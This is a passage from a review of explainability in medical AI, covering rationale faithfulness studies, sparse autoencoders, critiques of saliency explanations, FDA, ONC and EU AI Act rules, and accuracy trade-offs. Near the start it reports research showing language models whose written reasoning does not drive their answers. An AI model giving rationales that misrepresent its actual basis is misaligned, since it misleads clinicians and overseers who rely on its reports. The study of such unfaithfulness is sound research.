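Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined models' rationales as well as their answers. They edited questions in clinically important ways, such as changing the patient's age, reversing a negation or replacing "acute" with "chronic". When they changed a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning the team could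 read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the rationale.

Most of the unchanged answers are not mistakes, since two doctors who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. A good rationale may also leave out a detail that makes no difference to the answer. The mountain sickness case is more serious because the model described a different question from the one it was asked.

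Xu's team found further signs that a model's answer does not depend on its written reasoning. When they corrupted the reasoning and let the model continue from it, accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy also did not fall when they asked for the answer alone. Most of the models they tested were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the team could not read the reasoning of the three commercial ones. The answers of larger models may depend more on the written reasoning.

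A doctor can still check a rationale against a guideline, as with the levofloxacin advice. This check shows whether the recommendation is sound for this patient, but not whether the model would change it for a patient with different findings.

### Looking inside the network

All of these experiments use only the language model's inputs and outputs. Someone with access to its weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Reading them directly doesn't work, because one number usually helps represent many unrelated things, and one idea is spread over many numbers.

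A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle them. It learns a long list of features and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of only a few. In its basic form it works like this:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations and f says how strongly each feature is present. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make this sum as small as possible:

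(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalises every active feature, so most of them stay at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and name the feature after what they find. If feature 812 is active only on films with a pacemaker, they might call it "pacemaker". They can check whether the feature affects the output by steering, which means turning the feature up on a film without a pacemaker and seeing whether the model reports one.

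In *Insights into a Radiology-Specialised Multimodal Large Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They found features for tubes and pacemakers, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and changes since an earlier X-ray. Steering the model with features changed its reports in the intended direction only some of the time.

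That mixed result matters because a feature with a sensible name may have little influence on what the model writes. The team also used automated methods to name the features, and a name that fits the strongest examples can be wrong for the rest. The rebuilt activations never match the originals, so the missing part may contain something the model uses. A feature for fluid around the lungs shows that the network represents the fluid, but not that this representation led to a particular recommendation. A hospital that rents a commercial model cannot do this analysis itself, because the company keeps the weights.

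### Why critics distrust explanations at the bedside

Two papers from 2021 argue against requiring explanations in medicine. One, by Babic and colleagues, appeared in *Science*, and HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises it with quotations. Babic and colleagues accept that the opaque model is often the most accurate. They object that the explanation comes from a separate function that approximates the model, and so gives doctors a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding". With the two sepsis models above, a doctor who studied the bar chart would feel that she understood the model, but she could not tell which of the two she was using.

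They also object that explanations can be unstable. If changing a few pixels produces a different explanation for the same patient, a doctor would rightly doubt the device. They think explanations do little for accountability, because a medical system may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. When fairness requires clear reasons, as in deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

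Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a related point about images in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A map can mark part of a lung, but it cannot show which feature there the model used. The doctor has to guess, and she will tend to assume it was the feature she would have looked for. If the marked area contains a white patch, she may take the map as confirmation that the model used the patch, although it might have used the texture of the film. They recommend rigorous testing instead of a requirement for explanations, a position close to London's.

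Hatherley and colleagues add that an explanation describes how a model reached a judgement but does not justify it. A doctor who disagrees with the model wants to know whether the judgement is a good one. Seeing which features of a breast scan made the model rate a patient as high-risk gives the doctor little reason to change her mind, even if those features look relevant.

Amann and colleagues can answer part of this criticism. Developers can measure instability and reject unstable methods, and doctors can learn what a map does not show. The charge that explanations create false understanding is harder to answer, because it concerns how people respond to explanations, even faithful ones. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations mislead them more often than they help.

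### Explanations for developers and auditors

A defender can also concede that explanations don't help clinicians at the bedside and still argue that they help developers. Amann and colleagues stress that explanations let developers check a model before anyone tests it on patients. An explanation revealed that one network told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. In medicine, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and other tools to discover that COVID-19 networks relied on text markers.

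Developers can use unreliable explanations because they see many of them and can follow up with experiments. Suppose a method marks the wrong region in three films out of ten. A doctor who sees one map with a highlighted corner cannot tell whether the method or the model is wrong. A developer looks at 500 maps and finds that 150 of them highlight the corner where technicians place a text marker. She covers the marker on every film and runs the model again. If the AUC drops from 0.93 to 0.80, she can conclude from the experiment that the model was relying on the marker, even if the maps are unreliable.

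This defence also has limits. A developer needs a method that passes tests like Adebayo's, because she gains nothing from maps that stay the same when the model changes. She may also miss a shortcut she is not looking for. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo and others trained networks to depend on artefacts they had planted in the images. The explanation methods they tested did not reliably reveal artefacts the user did not already suspect, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to artefacts the network was not using.

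Auditors can find some faults in a model without any explanation of how it works. Amann and colleagues argue for explainability by citing a widely used American program that discriminated against Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed this bias in 2019 by showing that Black patients were considerably sicker than other patients with the same score. The program predicted the cost of care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill.

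A hospital could audit a language model in a similar way before buying it, without needing the model's weights or a theory of how it works. Staff could insert a wrong diagnosis into the referral letters of 200 old cases, then count how often the model adopts that diagnosis and how often its rationale mentions the letter.

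## What regulators require

To audit a model, a hospital needs information that the developer may provide only if a regulator requires it. United States and European Union rules mostly require disclosure, evidence that the software works, and enough information for a clinician to check or overrule it. Neither jurisdiction requires medical models to be interpretable.

### The American exemption for decision support

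American law treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. The guidance does not bind developers, but the statute behind it does. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

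- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

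A developer can still sell software that fails one of these tests, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Under the criterion about independent review, a developer who cannot or will not show the basis of a recommendation loses the exemption, but opaque models are not banned.

How the FDA treats software depends heavily on its input. The agency counts a radiologist's written report and a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it counts an X-ray as an image and a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. By the same logic, a 2HELPS2B calculator would pass the first test if a neurologist read the EEG and typed in the findings, but it would fail if the software read the EEG itself, even though the score would be the same.

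### What counts as the basis of a recommendation

The FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption disclose in detail the software's purpose, patients, inputs and development. They should describe the data so that doctors can judge whether their own patients are similar to those in it. They should also report the results of validation studies and identify any groups in which the algorithm performs unevenly or hasn't been tested. The FDA asks for this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

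Besides this general information about the model, the FDA wants the output to include facts about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs. It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program uses the patient's record and the radiologist's findings to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and states its purpose and its intended users and patients. The decision is not urgent. The FDA would still call the program a device because doctors lack three kinds of information: which facts from the record the program considers; whether the training and test data were independent, and their mix of sites, breast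 density and ethnicity; and "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

This last objection is close to a requirement to explain each output. An interpretable model would meet it easily. The developer of an opaque model might try to meet it with a bar chart of Shapley values, but the guidance sets no test of whether such a chart is faithful to the model. It mentions only that some developers may need usability testing, which can show that doctors understand the chart but not that it is faithful.

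In other examples, the "basis" is the medical evidence rather than the computation. The FDA would exempt a program that uses a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs if the program provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and explains how it chose the studies and ranked the drugs, including the basis for the ranking. An oncologist could then read the studies and form her own view. The FDA would not exempt a similar program for depression that withholds the full reports and does not identify which studies fit the patient.

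A language model could do well on this reading, since it can quote a guideline and list the patient's findings beside it. The doctor could review that evidence even if the model had based its answer on a referral letter instead. But the developer would struggle to describe the training data well enough for the doctor to judge whether they represent her patients. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. Experiments are needed to test whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently after they have seen it.

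### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA holds that software exempt from its device rules may offer clinicians options but not tell them what to do. Its 2022 guidance effectively required such software to give a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. Since January 2026 the agency has said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. Covington notes that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and does not define "clinically appropriate". Developers therefore depend on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules.

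Software for time-critical decisions gets no such leniency and cannot qualify, because the FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency also expects time pressure to increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. The 2022 guidance also excluded urgent uses, but on different legal grounds. Neither version defines when a decision becomes time-critical.

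The FDA's own examples show where the lines fall:

| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia | Exempt, if clinicians can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | No enforcement, if only that option is appropriate and the other criteria are met |
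| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement, on the same conditions |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Detects possible sepsis and alerts staff | Device |
| Highlights abnormalities in an image and grades the disease | Device |

The levofloxacin advice for the man with pneumonia resembles the antibiotic example, but the FDA might consider the decision urgent because he is seriously ill and needs treatment soon. A sepsis alert such as Epic's counts as a device. It would still count as one if the developer published every weight in the model, or replaced the model with a five-item score that nurses could add up themselves but that the software still used to raise an alarm.

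### Software that reads images

Image software is also regulated as a medical device whether or not it is interpretable, so the same holds for a network that compares a breast mass with prototypes and one that gives only a number. What a developer has to prove depends mainly on the device's risk and on whether a similar product already exists. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the developer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not always require a clinical trial.

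The FDA sets more specific requirements for some imaging software. Its regulation on radiology software that both detects and characterises disease (21 CFR 892.2090) requires developers to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. They must test the software alone and also show that people reading the images detect or diagnose disease better with its help. Those readers must match the intended users in training and experience. The label must warn of situations in which the software may fail.

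A developer can meet all of these requirements with an opaque network. The rule requires evidence of how well clinicians perform with the software, as Hatherley and colleagues would, but not of whether they understand it. London gets part of what he wants, because a cleared device comes with a stated use and test results, but the rule does not require a prospective trial that measures patient outcomes.

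The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, took a similar position in June 2024, when they jointly published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They ask developers to communicate clearly a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They therefore accept that the logic will not be available for some devices. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an account of that logic.

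The principles also cover who needs the information and when. A hospital manager choosing a product, a radiologist reading a film and a patient receiving the result need different facts. A warning about poor image quality is more useful on the screen than in a manual. The principles are not legally binding.

### The rise and fall of the American "model card"

Many predictive tools reach clinicians inside the electronic health record, where another agency has set the rules for disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for record systems. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid cuts in Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to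 Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC introduced what ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* calls the first transparency requirements of their kind for AI in certified systems. The rule required developers to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. ONC had first proposed 14 of them. The final number was 31, in nine categories, as Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* reports. People often called the result a "model card", a standard summary of how a developer designed and tested a model. It covered:

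- what the tool predicts, and for whom
- uses that the developer warns against
- the patients included in the training data, and how well those data suit the setting where the tool will run
- steps taken to make the tool fair
- tests on data from elsewhere, and who carried them out
- measures of accuracy and fairness
- plans for monitoring and updating the tool.

Developers also had to manage the risks of each predictive tool, which included analysing its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. A developer could comply by analysing the risks of an unintelligible model, so the rule did not require an interpretable one. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had to publish a summary of this work at a freely accessible link, review it every year and give ONC detailed documents on request. Certified systems also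 had to let selected users edit the source attributes and let clinicians send feedback on a tool's advice.

These duties addressed secrecy more than complexity. In a model card, Epic would have had to tell buyers whether anyone had tested its sepsis model on outside data, though the card would not have explained any single alert.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model card. It released the final version on 26 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register two days later, with most changes to decision support taking effect on 28 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rule removes the source attributes, users' ability to view and edit them, and the duty to manage risks. Certified systems must still collect feedback on advice based on published evidence, such as a reminder from a guideline.

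The rule is milder than the proposal in most other respects. ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It kept the privacy and security criteria after objections, but went ahead with its proposal on the model card.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to free developers' time, support innovation and attract competitors to the market. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that the whole rule is expected to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. For the decision support changes, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. In the proposal, it had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals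 health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, including one from the American Hospital Association asking ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves. Others warned that developers might sell removed functions back to them as premium features. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and may now be able to see what each one costs. It does not expect developers to pass their savings on to customers.

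ONC's evidence about clinical users is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the companies that bore the cost of the rule and concerns people who had little reason to open a model card during a consultation. A doctor seeing a patient will not read 31 items about a sepsis alert, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the alert needs to read them only once. The pathologists Cai's team interviewed wanted this kind of general information when they first encountered a system. If few clinicians read the cards, ONC could have asked for a one-page version for them and kept the full card for buyers.

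Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large university hospital can probably insist on them, while a small rural one has less bargaining power and fewer staff to interpret them. The National Law Review adds that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule, HTI-6.

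### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside body's approval under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Most AI that advises doctors falls in the first group because EU device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

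Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here usually the hospital. The developer must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. If the system can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must also describe that capability.

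In Article 13, the object of "interpret" is the system's output, so the article does not necessarily require an interpretable model. A radiologist can interpret a score of 0.8 if she knows that about 80% of films with that score show pneumonia, and that the network does badly on films from portable machines. She does not need to know how the network arrived at the score. The words "where applicable" also allow for systems that cannot explain their outputs at all. The article could also be read more strictly, on the view that nobody can use an output appropriately without some idea of the reasons for it. Courts or technical standards may eventually have to settle how much transparency is "sufficient".

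Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, override or stop the systems, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For interpreting outputs, the Article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include a saliency map. It does not require developers to provide one, and sets no standard of faithfulness for those who do. Being able to override the software also does not help a doctor recognise when she should.

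Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but few patients will be able to use it. The right applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But the right is limited to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover AI that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

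The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to AI systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for emergency patient triage, so a patient whom a triage program sent to the back of the queue may have that right. If a program that reads chest X-rays misses a patient's pneumonia, the patient has no such right, because Annex III does not list the reading of X-rays. Annex III also includes systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance.

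Even the triage patient could not demand to know how the program computed her ranking. The hospital might tell her that the program ranked her as less urgent because of her pulse and temperature, and that a nurse confirmed the ranking. If the program is opaque, the reason given for its ranking would be a post-hoc explanation, which may not be true.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in certain decisions made solely by automated means. This rule normally doesn't apply when a doctor makes the decision herself. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score could face the same argument.

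The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may become lighter. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of device law, the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a section of the Act whose products do not have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Articles 13 and 14 would then apply to a neural network that reads X-rays only to the extent that later device rules incorporated them.

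## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

American and European rules allow developers to sell opaque models, and the usual defence of such models is that they are more accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asserts "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, it says, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary.

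DARPA illustrated its claim with a chart of accuracy against explainability. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that neither axis has a unit. She also doubts that anyone could fairly compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In slides for prospective contractors, DARPA labelled explainability "notional".

The two claims are closer than they sound, because DARPA wrote that the trade-off "often" occurs and Rudin denies only that it is unavoidable. DARPA's test problems were classifying events in multimedia data and controlling simulated autonomous systems, whereas Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of meaningful measurements. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Interpretability may therefore affect accuracy differently for blood results, X-rays and free text.

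### Logistic regression and machine learning

The best-known evidence on tables of clinical variables is fairly old. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both logistic regression and machine learning, with 282 comparisons of AUC in total. The reviewers rated a comparison at low risk of bias only if the researchers had validated both models soundly and treated them alike when selecting variables beforehand, handling continuous variables, choosing candidate predictors and correcting for rare outcomes.

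Machine learning's apparent advantage over logistic regression came from comparisons that were flawed or too poorly reported to check. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning's AUC was higher by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale, which converts an AUC of A into ln(A / (1 − A)). A difference of that size would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85.

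The average difference was zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.18, so a small difference is possible. If regression scored 0.80, machine learning could score anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83.

The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning, although people can read a small tree, so its comparison was not between interpretable and opaque models. The trees did worse than the other machine learning methods, and including them may have hidden a slight advantage for the opaque models. But many of the studies may have underestimated how well regression can perform, because only seven of the 71 checked whether a predictor had a curved effect, as body temperature does when both very low and very high values are dangerous. Most of the studies (56) did not address calibration.

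Giving the models different inputs is another source of bias. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* rated three of its 12 studies at high risk of bias, and in all three the researchers had given machine learning and regression different predictors. If the machine learning model does better in such a study, nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the extra information caused the improvement.

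Rudin blames publication culture. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly. Tuning means choosing an algorithm's settings, such as how many trees it may build. Rudin adds that tuning one algorithm can change the results more than switching to another.

### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

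Opaque models for tabular data have improved since that review. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known, are large neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives the model records of past patients, and the model predicts a new patient's risk without further training.

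Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten models on eight data sets from a hospital in Jining, China. TabPFN and CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, did best overall, but their lead over logistic regression varied. On one data set, regression had an AUC of 0.831 and TabPFN 0.887. On another the gap was 0.014, and on a third regression scored 0.785 and the best model 0.786. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, is also opaque, but its AUC on the first data set was 0.350, which is worse than guessing.

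*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve tasks. The best older method beat TabPFN on ten of them, mostly by no more than 0.02 in AUC. This comparison somewhat favours the older methods, because the team picked the best of the twelve after seeing the results. The best older method was always an ensemble of trees, which is also opaque, and never logistic regression.

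Results from smaller studies are mixed. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* reports an AUC of 0.822 for TabPFN and 0.728 for logistic regression with the same ten predictors, though in a small sample. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression came out slightly ahead. The newer model does not always get more tuning. *ASD-Bench* (2026), an autism benchmark, compared an untuned TabPFN with fully tuned models, and TabPFN still had the highest AUC for children.

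Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, offer a reason for such mixed results. Tabular clinical datasets are often small and noisy, with few predictors and nearly linear effects, which suits regression. Complex models need more data before their flexibility improves accuracy.

Neither Wu's team nor Shaktah's tested an additive model with curves, the kind that narrowly beat two opaque methods in Caruana's pneumonia study. They measured how much accuracy a hospital loses by choosing logistic regression, but it might lose less with the best interpretable model.

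### Calibration and new hospitals

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, examined calibration and included an additive model. Researchers can see whether a real patient died but not how likely the death was, so Ebrahim simulated patients whose true risks were known and measured how far each model's predictions were from those risks.

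The reference was a form of logistic regression adapted to rare events. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the newest TabPFN had about the same calibration error as this regression. Its error was lower in the other four, which each had only 200 patients and about six events (a rate of 3%). Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random. Each foundation model was clearly better than the regression in 25% to 38% of these, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and clearly worse in none.

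When trained on only 200 patients, the additive model had the largest errors of any model, averaging 0.043 to 0.053, compared with 0.018 to 0.040 for regression. Fitting curves takes more data than fitting straight lines, so a hospital with few cases may do better with a simpler interpretable model.

These results come from a preprint and depend on the equivalence margins Ebrahim set. At event rates of 10% and 30%, differences in error of up to 0.01 counted as equivalent. The main scenarios had only eight predictors, and the results did not generalize well to the random scenarios.

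Ebrahim then tested the models on real patients from outside the development data. In one stroke data set, 80% of the patients used for development had died or become dependent, compared with 55% of the new patients. Every model got the overall level of risk badly wrong. For regression and the foundation models, the average error was 0.20 to 0.22. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 local patients reduced it to 0.014 to 0.023. Before adjustment, regression and the foundation models had differed by at most 0.024. A hospital that wants accurate risk estimates from any of these models would gain far more from adjusting the model to local patients than from switching to another.

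### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains such near-ties by the Rashomon set, the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In symbols:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε }

Here F is the family of models under consideration and ε is the extra error the hospital will tolerate. If ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that makes at most one more error per 100 patients than the best model.

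Noise tends to enlarge this set. Suppose that one model is right about 90% of patients and another about 86%, and that a random share q of the recorded outcomes is reversed. A prediction now matches the record if both are right or both are wrong. For a model with true accuracy a, the measured accuracy is:

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + a(1 − 2q)

If q is 20%, the two models score 74% and 71.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a hospital that tolerates a 3-point gap would now accept the second model.

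The effect on patients depends on the source of the noise. If people with identical records have different outcomes by chance, no model could predict the difference from those records, so the gap really is small. But if the noise comes from wrong diagnoses in the records, the better model is still right for 4 more patients in 100. A simple model can then look as good as a complex one because the hospital has measured both against those wrong diagnoses.

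A large Rashomon set may also contain no readable model, since its members could all be complicated in different ways. In Wu's near-tie, the set did contain one, because logistic regression was in it for any reasonable ε. Where regression trailed by 0.056, a model with curves might have closed the gap, but a developer would have to build one to find out.

Models in the set can also disagree about individual patients. Two models that are each right about 850 of 1,000 patients could give different answers for as many as 300, if they were never wrong about the same patient. Replacing one with the other would leave accuracy the same but change the advice for many patients. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

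### What a small loss means for patients

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 60 of them have cancer. An opaque model with a sensitivity of 90% detects 54 of the cancers. An interpretable model with a sensitivity of 87% detects about 52, so it misses about two more. If the models have equal specificity, they raise the same number of false alarms.

Even a small drop in specificity can matter. If specificity fell by one percentage point, about 99 more of the 9,940 healthy people would receive a false alarm.

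Two missed cancers would be serious if the difference between the models is real, but a study with only 60 cancers could not establish that it is. At that size, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. A developer who claims a 3-point advantage therefore needs far more cases to support it.

An AUC alone does not give these numbers. A model whose AUC is 0.02 lower puts two more of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order. This changes nobody's care if those pairs are far from the threshold for further tests, but if they are close to it, the model may miss more cancers than the small difference suggests.

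### Images and signals

The case for opaque networks is stronger for images, where the raw data are pixels. Rudin offers prototype networks as a counterexample, and they roughly matched the accuracy of opaque ones, but the task was identifying birds. Most birds in photographs have a visible head and feathers, whereas an early tumour may be faint and have no typical shape.

Some medical evidence supports concept bottleneck models, which diagnose from named findings. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade knee arthritis on X-rays, and the models were about as accurate as standard networks. The task suits the method because radiologists grade arthritis by findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A model loses little accuracy by relying on named findings if they largely determine the answer.

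Shortcuts complicate these comparisons. The AUC of Zech's pneumonia network fell from 0.931 on films from the hospitals where it was trained to 0.815 on films from elsewhere. Suppose a concept model scored 0.88 on the familiar films and 0.82 on the outside ones. A developer who tested only on familiar films would conclude that interpretability lowered the AUC by about 0.05, even though the concept model would be slightly more accurate in a new hospital. But a concept model could also learn shortcuts when estimating its concepts, so only a test on outside films can show which model is more accurate there.

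Struck's team compared the seizure score 2HELPS2B only with regression models that also used experts' readings of EEGs, so the results don't show whether interpretability reduces accuracy for such signals. A neural network that works from the raw signal might detect patterns that are not on the experts' list.

Comparing accuracy across studies can easily mislead, as research on spasticity, a muscle tightness that often follows a stroke, shows. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, reviewed 22 studies, most of which used muscle signals or motion sensors. The earliest, from 1998, used interpretable methods (decision trees and looking up similar cases) to grade severity with 74% to 76% accuracy. Later studies reached up to 95%. The studies also differed in their patients and sensors, so the lower accuracy may not be due to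 the interpretable methods. None tested its model on outside data, and Cao and colleagues rated all 22 at high risk of bias.

### Free text and open questions

An interpretable model can handle text if the question is fixed. To find radiology reports that mention pneumonia, a developer could add points for words such as "consolidation" and subtract points for phrases such as "no sign of". A doctor could read the whole list and see why the model missed a report that expressed the same finding in other words. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for classifying medical text and images.

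Open questions are harder because the answer does not come from a short list of categories. A doctor who asks which antibiotic suits a man with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy may next ask about his kidneys or his other drugs. In the 1970s, the program MYCIN recommended antibiotics using rules its developers had written by hand, and it could show which rules it had used. DARPA describes early systems of this kind as too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world.

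No interpretable model can currently answer open-ended questions across medicine as language models do. Rudin's rule would therefore allow language models for this task, but testing would still have to show that their answers are reliable enough to use.

A hospital can still use an interpretable model for part of the work. To grade pneumonia from admission notes, for example, a language model could extract the five CURB65 findings and quote the sentence that supports each one, and ordinary software could then add up the points. If the note says "no longer confused" and the model records confusion, the doctor can spot the mistake by reading the quoted sentence. She can check everything that goes into the score, even though she cannot follow how the model reads the note.

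This arrangement cannot predict death better than CURB65 itself. A language model that estimated the risk from the whole note might do better. To find out, the hospital would have to test both on the same patients and compare their calibration as well as their AUC.

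## How the performance of clinicians with AI is measured

A hospital needs to know how well its clinicians decide with a model's help, as well as how accurate the model is. It can handle each case in three ways: the clinician decides alone, the AI decides alone, or the clinician decides after seeing the AI's output. Augmentation means that the team of clinician and AI does better than the clinician alone. Complementarity means that the team does better than either one alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines complementarity as the team having a strictly lower error than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

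*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a healthcare review that separates "weak" from "strong" complementarity, which seems to be much the same distinction in different words.

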